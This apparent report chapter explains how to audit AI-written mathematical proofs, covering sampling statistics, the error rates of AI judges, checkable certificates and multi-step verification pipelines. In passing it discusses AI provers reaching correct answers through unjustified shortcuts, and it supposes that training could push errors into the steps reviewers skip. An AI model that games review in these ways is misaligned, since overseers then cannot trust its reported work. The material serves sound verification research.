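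This version ignores false alarms. In a review of methods for showing that livestock are free of an infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that veterinary surveys can usually ignore them too, because someone investigates every positive result. An audit of proofs also has to follow up every alleged error, and the 30 reviews do not include time for this.

Proofs from one project tend to share methods and lemmas, so an error in one makes errors in the others more likely. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) adjusts for this kind of clustering with a "design effect", 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 to 1. If the 30 proofs come five each from six projects and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 30 reviews then give only about as much information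 as 17 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 16 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI proofs, so it is safer to take one proof from each of 30 projects where possible.

### Can an AI checker replace some of the audit?

An AI checker can read the whole collection, so its verdicts seem worth using, but its acceptance rate alone is misleading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction. If the checker accepts a share A of the solutions, the share that is valid is (A − 1 + TNR) / (TNR − FNR), where TNR is the share of invalid solutions it rejects and FNR is the share of valid solutions it rejects. People must first review solutions themselves to measure both rates.

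The filter with a catch rate of 58 per cent and a false rejection rate of 5 per cent halves the experts' reading, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many candidates are valid. At a base rate of 5 per cent, it accepts 44.65 per cent of candidates, and correcting for its error rates gives the right base rate. If someone instead estimates the catch rate at 56 per cent, the corrected figure drops to 1.3 per cent, and at 60 per cent it rises to 8.5 per cent. Measuring the catch rate to within two percentage points (one standard error) takes about 600 solutions known to be invalid. Experts could estimate the base rate just as precisely by reviewing about 37 random candidates without using the checker.

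Choi and colleagues found this to be common. They had eight AI models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Even under ideal assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs. It never did so on a second set of questions, which included images. The same arithmetic applies to checking proofs, although judging multiple-choice answers is a different task.

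Dividing the collection into groups is an easier way to improve an audit. Choi and colleagues grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, sampled at random within each group, and weighted the results by group size. This works even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because it only decides the grouping. In theory, the best plan gives each group a share of the reviews proportional to its size times √(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the share of correct answers in the group, so groups with mixed results get more reviews relative to their size. With 200 labels, this plan had a typical error of 2.41 percentage points. Sampling each group in proportion to its size did almost as well, at 2.46 points, and doesn't require knowing θ in advance. Giving every group the same number of reviews was much worse, at 4.56 points.

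Auditors can also combine AI scores with random human reviews, so that a bad checker makes the result less precise but not invalid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method with people labelling 5 to 15 per cent of the items. Its error guarantees held even when all the AI judges failed together on about 8 per cent of items, because the guarantees rest on the random human reviews. The human share should not be too small, though. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) used a strong AI model as its expensive judge and a weak one as its cheap judge. It used the expensive judge on 5 per cent of items, but calculated that about 17 per cent would have given the most precise result for the money.

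If the aim is instead to correct verdicts, people can review the most doubtful ones. *AURA* (2026) does this for AI judgments of chatbot answers. People verify about 3 per cent of the judgments, and the method often matches others that use far more human labels. But the error rate among doubtful cases is not the error rate of the whole collection, so an auditor who also wants to estimate the overall rate has to reserve some reviews for a random sample.

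### Which steps of a long proof to read

Random sampling works much less well within a single proof than across a collection of proofs, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof, while a collection with a few bad proofs may still be useful. Suppose a proof has 400 steps, one of them fatally wrong, and a reviewer perfectly checks 40 chosen at random. The reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of finding the bad step, and would need to check 380 steps to have a 95 per cent chance.

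Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a clean partial check should add. Suppose a reviewer thinks a proof has a 50 per cent chance of being valid, then checks a tenth of it and finds no error. An invalid proof with one bad step would pass this check 90 per cent of the time, so the chance that the proof is valid rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53 per cent.

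Random checks are more likely to find an error when a proof has several, but a small number of checks will still usually miss them all. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) merged the referees' reports on 13 flawed proofs from First Proof's second round and counted 24 distinct errors, or nearly two per proof. If a 400-step proof has two fatal errors, checking 40 random steps has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 311 checks.

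Longer write-ups make random checks more likely to miss errors. Bańka and Chudziak assembled sets of true and false factual claims and checked five claims from each set at random. A set of 10 claims, two of them false, passed 22 per cent of the time. When they added true claims until the set had 80, it passed 88 per cent of the time. AI proofs that explain routine steps in great detail and rush the hard ones weaken a random check in the same way, whether or not training encouraged this style.

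Choosing steps by risk works better than choosing them at random if the reviewer knows where errors tend to be. Suppose 40 of the 400 steps look risky because they cite outside theorems or appeal to "standard arguments", and 60 per cent of fatal errors occur in such steps. If the proof has one fatal error, reading those 40 steps finds it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for 40 steps chosen at random.

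Where a proof is most likely to go wrong, however, depends on the model and the kind of problem. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sorted the 94 failed proofs of one strong model, GPT-5.5, by type of error. Strategic failures, such as misreading the problem or aiming at the wrong conclusion, made up 44 per cent, and only one failure was a computational error. For a weaker model, reasoning errors were the largest group, at 46 per cent. Misapplied theorems and citation errors were rare for GPT-5.5 in this benchmark, whereas wrong citations were common in First Proof. A reviewer should therefore read the statement and the overall plan before sampling any steps, because every step may be correct in a proof of the wrong theorem.

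Risk-based selection also fails if errors move to the steps that reviewers skip, as they might when training rewards a prover for passing review. Reading only the 40 risky steps would then find nothing. A reviewer could instead read 30 risky steps and 10 chosen at random from the 360 routine ones. In the first example, this lowers the chance of finding the error from 60 to 46 per cent. If all the fatal errors moved to the routine steps, the 10 random checks would find one in only 3 per cent of proofs. Over 50 such proofs, though, the chance of finding at least one is about 76 per cent, and that would warn reviewers that their idea of a risky step is out of date.

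Dependency-based selection works backwards from the conclusion to find the steps it needs. In a formal proof, software can do this exactly. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that follows the links from a theorem through the project's definitions and skips the proofs, because Lean has already checked them. A person then reads only the items whose meaning can change what the theorem claims. In an informal proof, this selection reduces the reviewer's work much less, because nothing has checked the steps. If 120 of the 400 steps belong to remarks or unused lemmas, the reviewer can ignore them, but 40 random checks among the remaining 280 still have only a 14 per cent chance of finding a single fatal error.

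The order of checks also matters, because a reviewer can stop at the first fatal error. It makes sense to begin with the checks most likely to find one per hour of work. Opening a cited paper to see whether it contains a theorem takes minutes, while reworking a long estimate may take a day. This order saves time only on invalid proofs, because a proof that passes the quick checks still needs a person or software to check every step it depends on.

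### A second reviewer or a new case

When reviewers have time left over, reading new candidates is usually better for estimating a collection's reliability than rereading ones a colleague has already judged. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how to allocate human labels of emotion across recordings and dialogues. The first extra label on an item improved predictions about two and a half to three times as much as the second, and spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested. Opinions about emotions should differ more than opinions about proofs, so a second review of a proof is probably worth even less when the first reviewer is reliable.

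A second review becomes worthwhile once a reviewer has accepted a proof and somebody wants to rely on it. With the 58 per cent filter and the base rate of 5 per cent, experts receive 8.4 invalid candidates for each valid one. Suppose a reviewer accepts every valid proof and catches 90 per cent of the invalid ones. The reviewer then accepts 0.84 invalid proofs for each valid one, so only 54 per cent of accepted proofs are valid. If a second, independent reviewer with the same skill rereads only the accepted proofs, the share rises to 92 per cent. The first reading takes 9.4 reviews per valid proof, and the second adds only 1.84.

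We can roughly compare reading a new candidate with rereading an accepted proof. Let V be the value of finding one more valid proof and L the loss from accepting an invalid one. Reading a new candidate has an 11 per cent chance of gaining V and a 9 per cent chance of losing L. Rereading an accepted proof has a 41 per cent chance of preventing a loss of L. Rereading is therefore worth more whenever L is greater than about a fifth of V, which will be true of nearly any theorem that other people intend to use. It may not be true in an exploratory search where someone will formalize the promising proofs anyway.

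Hard2Verify is a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition-level problems, which experts labelled step by step. They labelled 42 solutions as valid, but Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and found that five of these were invalid, which another expert confirmed. One of the five claimed that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles and no three share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square with its top half left whole and its bottom half split in two by a vertical cut. If the re-examination found every mislabelled solution, the original experts had caught 158 of 163 invalid solutions, or 97 per cent, but 12 per cent of the solutions they accepted were wrong. Rereading only the 42 accepted solutions would have exposed all five.

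The gain from a second review depends on the second reviewer catching errors that the first one missed. If half of the first reviewer's misses are errors that nobody in the field would notice, the second review raises the share of valid proofs from 54 to about 70 per cent, rather than 92. A reviewer from a neighbouring field, or one who hasn't seen the first report, may be more useful than a stronger specialist with the same habits as the first reviewer.

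Extra reviews also give a valid proof more chances to be wrongly rejected. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same point about repeated rounds of checking. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid proofs, requiring three acceptances rejects about 14 per cent of them. Reviewers can avoid most of these rejections by settling each objection on its merits instead of counting votes.

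Even in an audit, it is worth having a second reviewer check a few of the proofs, because the bound on the error rate depends on the reviewers' catch rate, the share of errors they find. Choi and colleagues show that when nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one verdict per item cannot determine the true error rate, however many items they review. Having two people review the same proofs supplies some of the missing information. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors in a set of proofs and another, working separately, finds 8, of which 6 are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60 per cent, and the first found 6 of the second one's 8, which suggests 75 per cent. Together they found 12 errors, and these rates imply a total of about 13. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, because both reviewers will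 miss them.

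## Which results can be checked without following the reasoning?

Some results can be checked directly, without an expert reading the reasoning behind them. Suppose an AI system reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two factors, even if the system found them by luck or by a method that nobody understands. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra data that makes a result easy to check.

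### Factors, counterexamples and solver logs

A certificate can be hard to find and still easy to check. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but nobody knew its factors until Frank Nelson Cole announced them in 1903. They are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, and a person can check them by multiplying them on paper.

Each certificate supports one exact claim, which may be weaker than the result that needs checking. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to write a 32-digit number as the product of six consecutive primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Multiplying the six numbers confirms that they are factors, but the checker must also confirm that all six are prime and that no other prime lies between them. For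 numbers this small, trial division by the primes up to 447 is enough.

An explicit counterexample can also be a certificate. Euler conjectured that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this with 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Some counterexamples also need a proof. Zhou's pair of groups refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture only if the two groups differ while the algebraic objects built from them match, and no simple calculation shows that.

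Certifying that something does not exist is harder than certifying that it does. A logic solver, usually called a SAT solver, looks for values that make every condition in a list true. If it finds them, those values are the certificate. If there are none, the solver can log the deductions that lead to a contradiction. For example, "a or b" and "a or not b" together force a to be true, whatever b is, but "not a or c" and "not a or not c" force a to be false. A small program can recheck each deduction in the log, so nobody has to trust the solver, which is usually large and complicated.

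In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that if we colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² must have the same colour. The solver's log took up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read. People still had to confirm that the conditions given to the solver expressed the problem, but this was easy because each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, needs only two conditions, one ruling out all red and the other all blue. Like the log, a formal proof in Lean is a certificate, but it can be used for a much wider range of claims.

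### Random tests for long calculations

Some calculations have no separate certificate, but a checker can test the result with much less computation than redoing the work. Suppose an AI system multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and reports the product C. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test. The checker chooses a list r of n random 0s and 1s, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. The two always agree if C is correct, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if C is wrong.

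For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. Two of the four choices of r expose the error.

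The bound of 1/2 holds for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. With the other entries of r held fixed, changing the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes one entry of (AB − C)r by d, so that entry of the product can't be zero both times. At least one of the two equally likely values of the j-th entry of r therefore exposes the error.

Each new random r gives another chance to catch the error. After 20 trials, the probability of missing it is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) gives the work per trial as three products of a matrix and a vector, or about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, 20 trials take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product.

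Checkers can reduce the number of trials by choosing the entries of r from a larger set. *Maverick* (2026), which uses the test to check AI computations that a user has outsourced, works in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. A wrong product then passes one trial with probability at most 1 divided by the size of the field. With a prime near 2⁶¹, this probability is less than one in 10¹⁸. The test saves no work when the claimed result is a matrix times a single vector, because checking it takes as much work as computing it.

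The prover must not know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 1), it could report a first row of (20, 21) instead of (19, 22), and the test would pass because both rows add up to 41. Fixed checksums have the same weakness. They leave infinitely many error patterns undetectable, according to the 2017 paper on Freivalds' test.

A similar test works for long algebraic derivations, where mistakes by AI systems in First Proof were sometimes hard to find. Suppose a proof depends on two polynomials being equal. The checker substitutes random numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If the polynomials differ, let d be the degree of their difference. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if the checker chooses each variable's value at random from a set of s numbers, the two sides match with probability at most d/s.

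For example, (a² + b²)(c² + d²) equals (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². If a proof has a plus sign in place of the minus, the two sides differ by 4abcd, which has degree 4. If the two sides are compared at values chosen independently at random from 0 to 999, the probability of missing the error is at most 4/1,000, or 0.4 per cent. The actual probability is 0.3994 per cent, because the test misses the error only if at least one variable is zero. Choosing from a billion values lowers the bound to 4 in a billion.

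A mismatch in either test proves the claim is false, while agreement leaves a small, known chance of error. The checker has to use exact arithmetic because rounding can make two equal quantities look different.

### Guaranteed bounds on numbers

Interval arithmetic deals with rounding when a claim depends on numbers such as π. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. For example, OpenAI's sphere-packing result includes the constant ½ log₂(2π/e). π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and e lies between 2.7182 and 2.7183, so 2π/e lies between 2.3113 and 2.3116, and the constant lies between 0.6043 and 0.6045. This proves that the constant is greater than 0.604. Proving that it is greater than 0.6044 would take more digits of π and e.

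Interval arithmetic can also prove a claim about every number in a range. Suppose we want to show that x² − x + 1 is positive for all x from 0 to 1. In this range, x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 0, so the method puts the total between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out zero. If we split the range in half, the bounds become 0.5 to 1.25 for the lower half and 0.25 to 1.5 for the upper half, so the expression is always positive. Harder problems can need millions of pieces, but a computer can check them all. If the bounds for any piece still include zero, the claim is neither proved nor disproved.

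### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, an internal Claude model solved a historical puzzle in cryptography, and outsiders could check the answer by running a short program. The puzzle concerned elliptic curves, equations that underlie many digital signatures. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of these curves of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that nearly every b should be secure, but someone could in principle engineer a value that weakens the encryption.

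The designers derived b from a starting value, or seed, using a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, so nobody could choose b directly. But the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried many until one gave a weak curve. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and people searched for the phrase without success.

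Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds for the NIST curves came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. For the curve P-256, the starting value is 871696354, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to a moment on 16 August 1997. The program took the generator's output 20 bytes at a time and tested each block as a seed. The 1,842nd block is the published seed. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to verify the claim and lists a clock time and block number for each curve.

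A checker can verify these numbers by running the generator and comparing the output, without knowing how Claude found them. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, reports that Claude noticed a pattern in the binary digits of some seeds and used a technique called lattice reduction to work back to the clock times.

The match is also far too exact to be an accident. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so taking 10,000 blocks for each second gives about 6 × 10¹¹ candidate seeds, out of more than 10⁴⁸ possible ones. The chance that any of them matches a given random seed is less than one in 10³⁶.

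Running the program shows where the seeds came from, but it doesn't rule out NSA influence over the curves. Valsorda found roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others were left out. In the P-256 run, the 876th block would also have worked. Valsorda therefore allows for some choice. If the NSA could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had about a billion (2³⁰) options. One technique that cryptographers had proposed for planting a weakness would have used 2⁷⁰ options.

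Cook concludes that the curves were not seeded with a backdoor, which is more than the program alone can show. A billion options would be enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, though not a much rarer one. Cryptographers have studied these curves for 25 years without finding a weakness of the more common kind, which is a good argument that none exists, but a reviewer has to weigh it.

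Claude produced two other results, only one of which a reviewer can check by running code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. A reviewer can test the HAWK attack by running Anthropic's released code against HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a target for attacks. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that the AES attack, on seven of the cipher's ten rounds, still needs an impractical amount of data. Nobody can carry it out in full, so a reviewer has to check the argument that it would work.

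### Claims about infinitely many cases

Most claims about infinitely many cases have no known short certificate. Testing examples can refute such a claim but can't prove it. For instance, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but equals 41² when n = 40. Polynomial identities are an exception, and testing enough points can prove them, because a nonzero polynomial can't be zero at too many points. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 is far too long for a person to read.

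### When two calculations share a mistake

If a result has no certificate, a second person or program can redo the calculation. Agreement is reassuring only if the two calculations are unlikely to share a mistake. Suppose each of two programs is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25 per cent of the time, and even then they would rarely give the same wrong answer. But if a fifth of the errors come from a misreading that both programs share, they agree on a wrong answer at least 1 per cent of the time.

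Published answers can be wrong too. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Another question, on metal fatigue, did not state the maximum number of load cycles needed to answer it. The official answer used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. Two programs that both used 10⁷ would agree with each other and with the official answer, so comparing their results would not reveal the missing assumption.

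It therefore helps to make the second calculation as different as possible from the first. The second person can start from the original problem instead of the first person's equations, use other software, and try a different method. Both calculations should also reproduce a few cases whose answers are known.

### Correct answers from invalid arguments

A correct final answer can have a wrong argument behind it. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3.

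*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of this problem, though newer models have since overtaken the 2025 models it tested. Thirteen judges with strong competition backgrounds graded 5,062 AI-written proofs. For one group of problems with definite final answers, the judges saw only solutions that had reached the correct answer. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 per cent of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30 per cent. The judges' own errors might explain part of Gemini's loss. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4 per cent of the time, which suggests that each was wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

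To see how such answers arise, Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to study 29 reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The traces came from o3-mini-high, another 2025 model, on problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. Thirteen ended in the correct answer. In one case the model guessed a correct conjecture, made no attempt to prove it, and used it to get the right answer. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. About 75 per cent of the 29 traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. These shares may not be typical, because the sample was small and OpenAI supplied the traces from its own run on a subset of the problems.

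Newer models still sometimes give correct answers with faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (about 16 per cent) contained a reasoning error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and sound reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models.

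Ren and colleagues used a panel of AI judges to look for shortcuts, rather than errors, in 3,528 solutions from eleven models. A shortcut was a guess, a search or any other method that replaced the reasoning a problem was meant to test. The panel flagged shortcuts in 8.2 per cent of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21 per cent from GPT-5.5 and 44.1 per cent from the much older GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the flagged share rose from 2.2 per cent on easy problems to 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam.

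Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17 per cent of sound solutions. But at these error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30 per cent of solutions use a shortcut, so the lower of their figures could be too high.

A result reached by a shortcut can still be reliable. Ren and colleagues count the search for six consecutive primes as a shortcut, but anyone can confirm the answer, so somebody who only needs the factors can accept them. The shortcut matters more to somebody who wants to know whether the model can solve the next problem, particularly if that answer will have no certificate.

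In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, but the share that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. The models declined 22.5 per cent of the problems. Most of the lost correct answers had come from shortcuts, though the instructions also reduced the number of sound solutions.

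Giving a checker the correct answer doesn't solve the problem. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having it raised the share of flawed solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when the final answer was right and the reasoning was wrong. A second test gave seven of the models a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. They then flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. At least for AI checkers, it seems safer to get a verdict on the argument before revealing the answer.

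## How well do AI models find errors in proofs?

Most informal proofs come without a certificate, so someone has to read the argument. AI models can do much of this reading, and in some papers they have found mistakes that human reviewers missed. But they also miss errors that experts find and object to correct steps, and different models tend to miss the same errors. How much they catch depends on both the model and how people organize the checking.

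### One model, one verdict

The simplest method is to give a model the problem and the proof and ask whether the proof is valid. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, in which experts marked the errors. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the model's explanation agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Model | False rejection rate | Catch rate | Catch rate with the right explanation |
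|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few valid proofs but accepted more than 60 per cent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many invalid proofs but wrongly rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. About a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. A reviewer who checks such an objection and finds it mistaken could wrongly conclude that the proof is valid.

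These rates are for difficult cases, because the researchers kept only proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are also newer than every model in the table, so the figures probably understate what the best models can now do.

Grading competition proofs is still hard for models, even when the errors are planted. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put errors into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, with each error meant to lower the score by a set number of points out of seven. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions, giving the same score 58 per cent of the time and scores within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time. None of the 20 models tested matched the expert grades as closely as the experts matched each other.

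*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a test on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, with 29 known errors in proofs or equations. A single call to a model found more than half of the errors, and Google's own checking system found nearly all of them. The test counted only whether a report included the known error, so a model that objected to every line would also have scored well.

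### Reading the same proof many times

A model that reads a proof twice may give two different verdicts, because its output is partly random. One remedy is to ask it many times and follow the majority, but this barely helps if the error is hard to see. If a model notices an error in 20 per cent of independent readings, the chance that it rejects the proof in a majority of 16 readings is about 0.15 per cent. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that majority voting left a model's performance almost unchanged.

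They instead use what they call pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any single reading finds an error. In the same example, this catches the error 97 per cent of the time. But each extra reading, like each extra human review, adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof. If that risk is 2 per cent per reading, 16 readings will reject 28 per cent of valid proofs.

Huang and colleagues got better results for the same amount of computation by varying which part of the proof the model concentrates on. In their progressive version, the model reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven readings. On 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66 to 82 per cent, but the share of correct solutions it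 wrongly rejected also rose, from 8 to 15 per cent.

A compromise between these two rules is to count the votes to reject and set a threshold that keeps false rejections within a limit. Nie and colleagues used this kind of voting as the baseline for OSVERIFY, their filter for reducing the number of expert reviews, and found that adding votes soon stops helping. With the model gpt-oss-120b and a 5 per cent limit on false rejections, going from 16 to 64 votes changed the catch rate from 41.4 to 39.7 per cent on a set of Putnam competition solutions. On research-level solutions, the rate stayed at 35.6 per cent.

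Extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the model objects to a proof. If the model objects to a valid proof in 40 per cent of readings and to an invalid one in 30 per cent, adding votes will not rank them correctly. Improving the ranking requires the model to check the proofs in a different way.

### Checking one block at a time

A model checking a long proof has to keep track of many definitions and assumptions at once, and models tend to do worse as the text gets longer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, describes a way to split up the task, in which a model rewrites the proof as blocks in ordinary mathematical language. Each block gives its premises, its conclusion, the argument that connects them, and the other blocks that the argument uses. No block may depend on itself, directly or through other blocks, because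 that would make the proof circular.

The model then checks the blocks one at a time. It takes the conclusions of the other blocks as given, but checks that their premises hold wherever an argument uses them. Another call to the model gathers the objections and decides which matter, using a standard that the user describes in words. For example, an author preparing a paper may want to hear about typos, while someone screening candidates may not. The process can run several times, and an objection from any run counts.

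One AI-written solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem shows why this helps. The solution first proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. A reader of the full solution could easily miss the change. In the block for the lemma, the earlier statement appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the model caught the error.

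Barkallah and colleagues compared block checking with ordinary reading by the same model. On the competition solutions in Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but block checking flagged 28 per cent fewer correct steps as wrong per solution.

Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a specific lemma or theorem, with 109 known errors in all. Block checking found more of these errors than ordinary reading, but both methods missed roughly 40 per cent after eight runs. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the number of false alarms is uncertain.

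A stronger model, GPT-5.5, checked 16 solutions from First Proof's second round on which the referees had agreed. One run of block checking found 66 per cent of the errors the referees had reported, while ordinary reading found 54 per cent. With either method, about a quarter of the model's objections matched nothing in the referees' reports. Further runs raised block checking's share to 71 per cent but hardly changed the result for ordinary reading.

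Block checking depends on an accurate rewrite. If the model fixes a bad step without flagging the change, the checker approves an argument that differs from the paper's. Barkallah and colleagues therefore added an optional step in which a model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences, but the same model could overlook the change again.

### Proposing errors and then judging them

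Nie and colleagues designed OSVERIFY around the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. A checker looking for errors has to consider every step and many ways each could fail. If it is given the objection "this theorem needs a bounded function, and f is unbounded", it only has to look up the theorem's conditions and see whether f meets them.

A test of this idea used gpt-oss-120b on research-level solutions and measured its performance by AUROC. For whole solutions, this is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid solution gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one. A checker that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors, separating those that invalidate a solution from minor or imaginary ones.

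The two scores are not directly comparable. The 0.90 covers only errors that a model had already proposed, and GPT-6 Astra, not a human expert, decided which were substantial. A checker that judges every proposed error correctly can still accept an invalid proof if nobody proposed the real error.

OSVERIFY therefore puts separate effort into raising objections and judging them. A model first cuts the solution in two at a suitable place, then cuts each part again unless it is too small to split usefully. In the main experiments it stops after two rounds of cuts, which gives up to seven pieces to examine: the whole solution, its two main parts and their four subdivisions. Deeper splitting adds little on the sets that Nie and colleagues tested.

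For each piece, a "proposer" model receives the problem, the full solution and the piece to focus on. It lists possible errors, quotes the passage that contains each one, and explains how the error would invalidate the solution. It can return an empty list. When it examines the whole solution, its instructions emphasize large failures, such as a missing case or a proof of a different statement. The program then merges identical objections.

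Next, a "validator", normally the same model with different instructions, examines one proposed error at a time with the problem and full solution in view. It classifies the error as not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. The program asks for this verdict 16 times and records the share of "substantial" votes. If p(e) is that share for a proposed error e, the score of the solution is

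s = the largest p(e) among all its proposed errors,

or zero if there are none. The filter rejects the solution if s reaches a chosen threshold.

For example, if a solution has three objections with 2, 5 and 15 "substantial" votes out of 16, its score is 15/16. A solution with ten objections that get 5 votes each scores 5/16. Using the maximum makes sense because one substantial error invalidates a proof, while ten doubtful objections may all be wrong. But each extra objection also raises the chance that a valid solution gets a high score, so the validator must be good at dismissing false objections.

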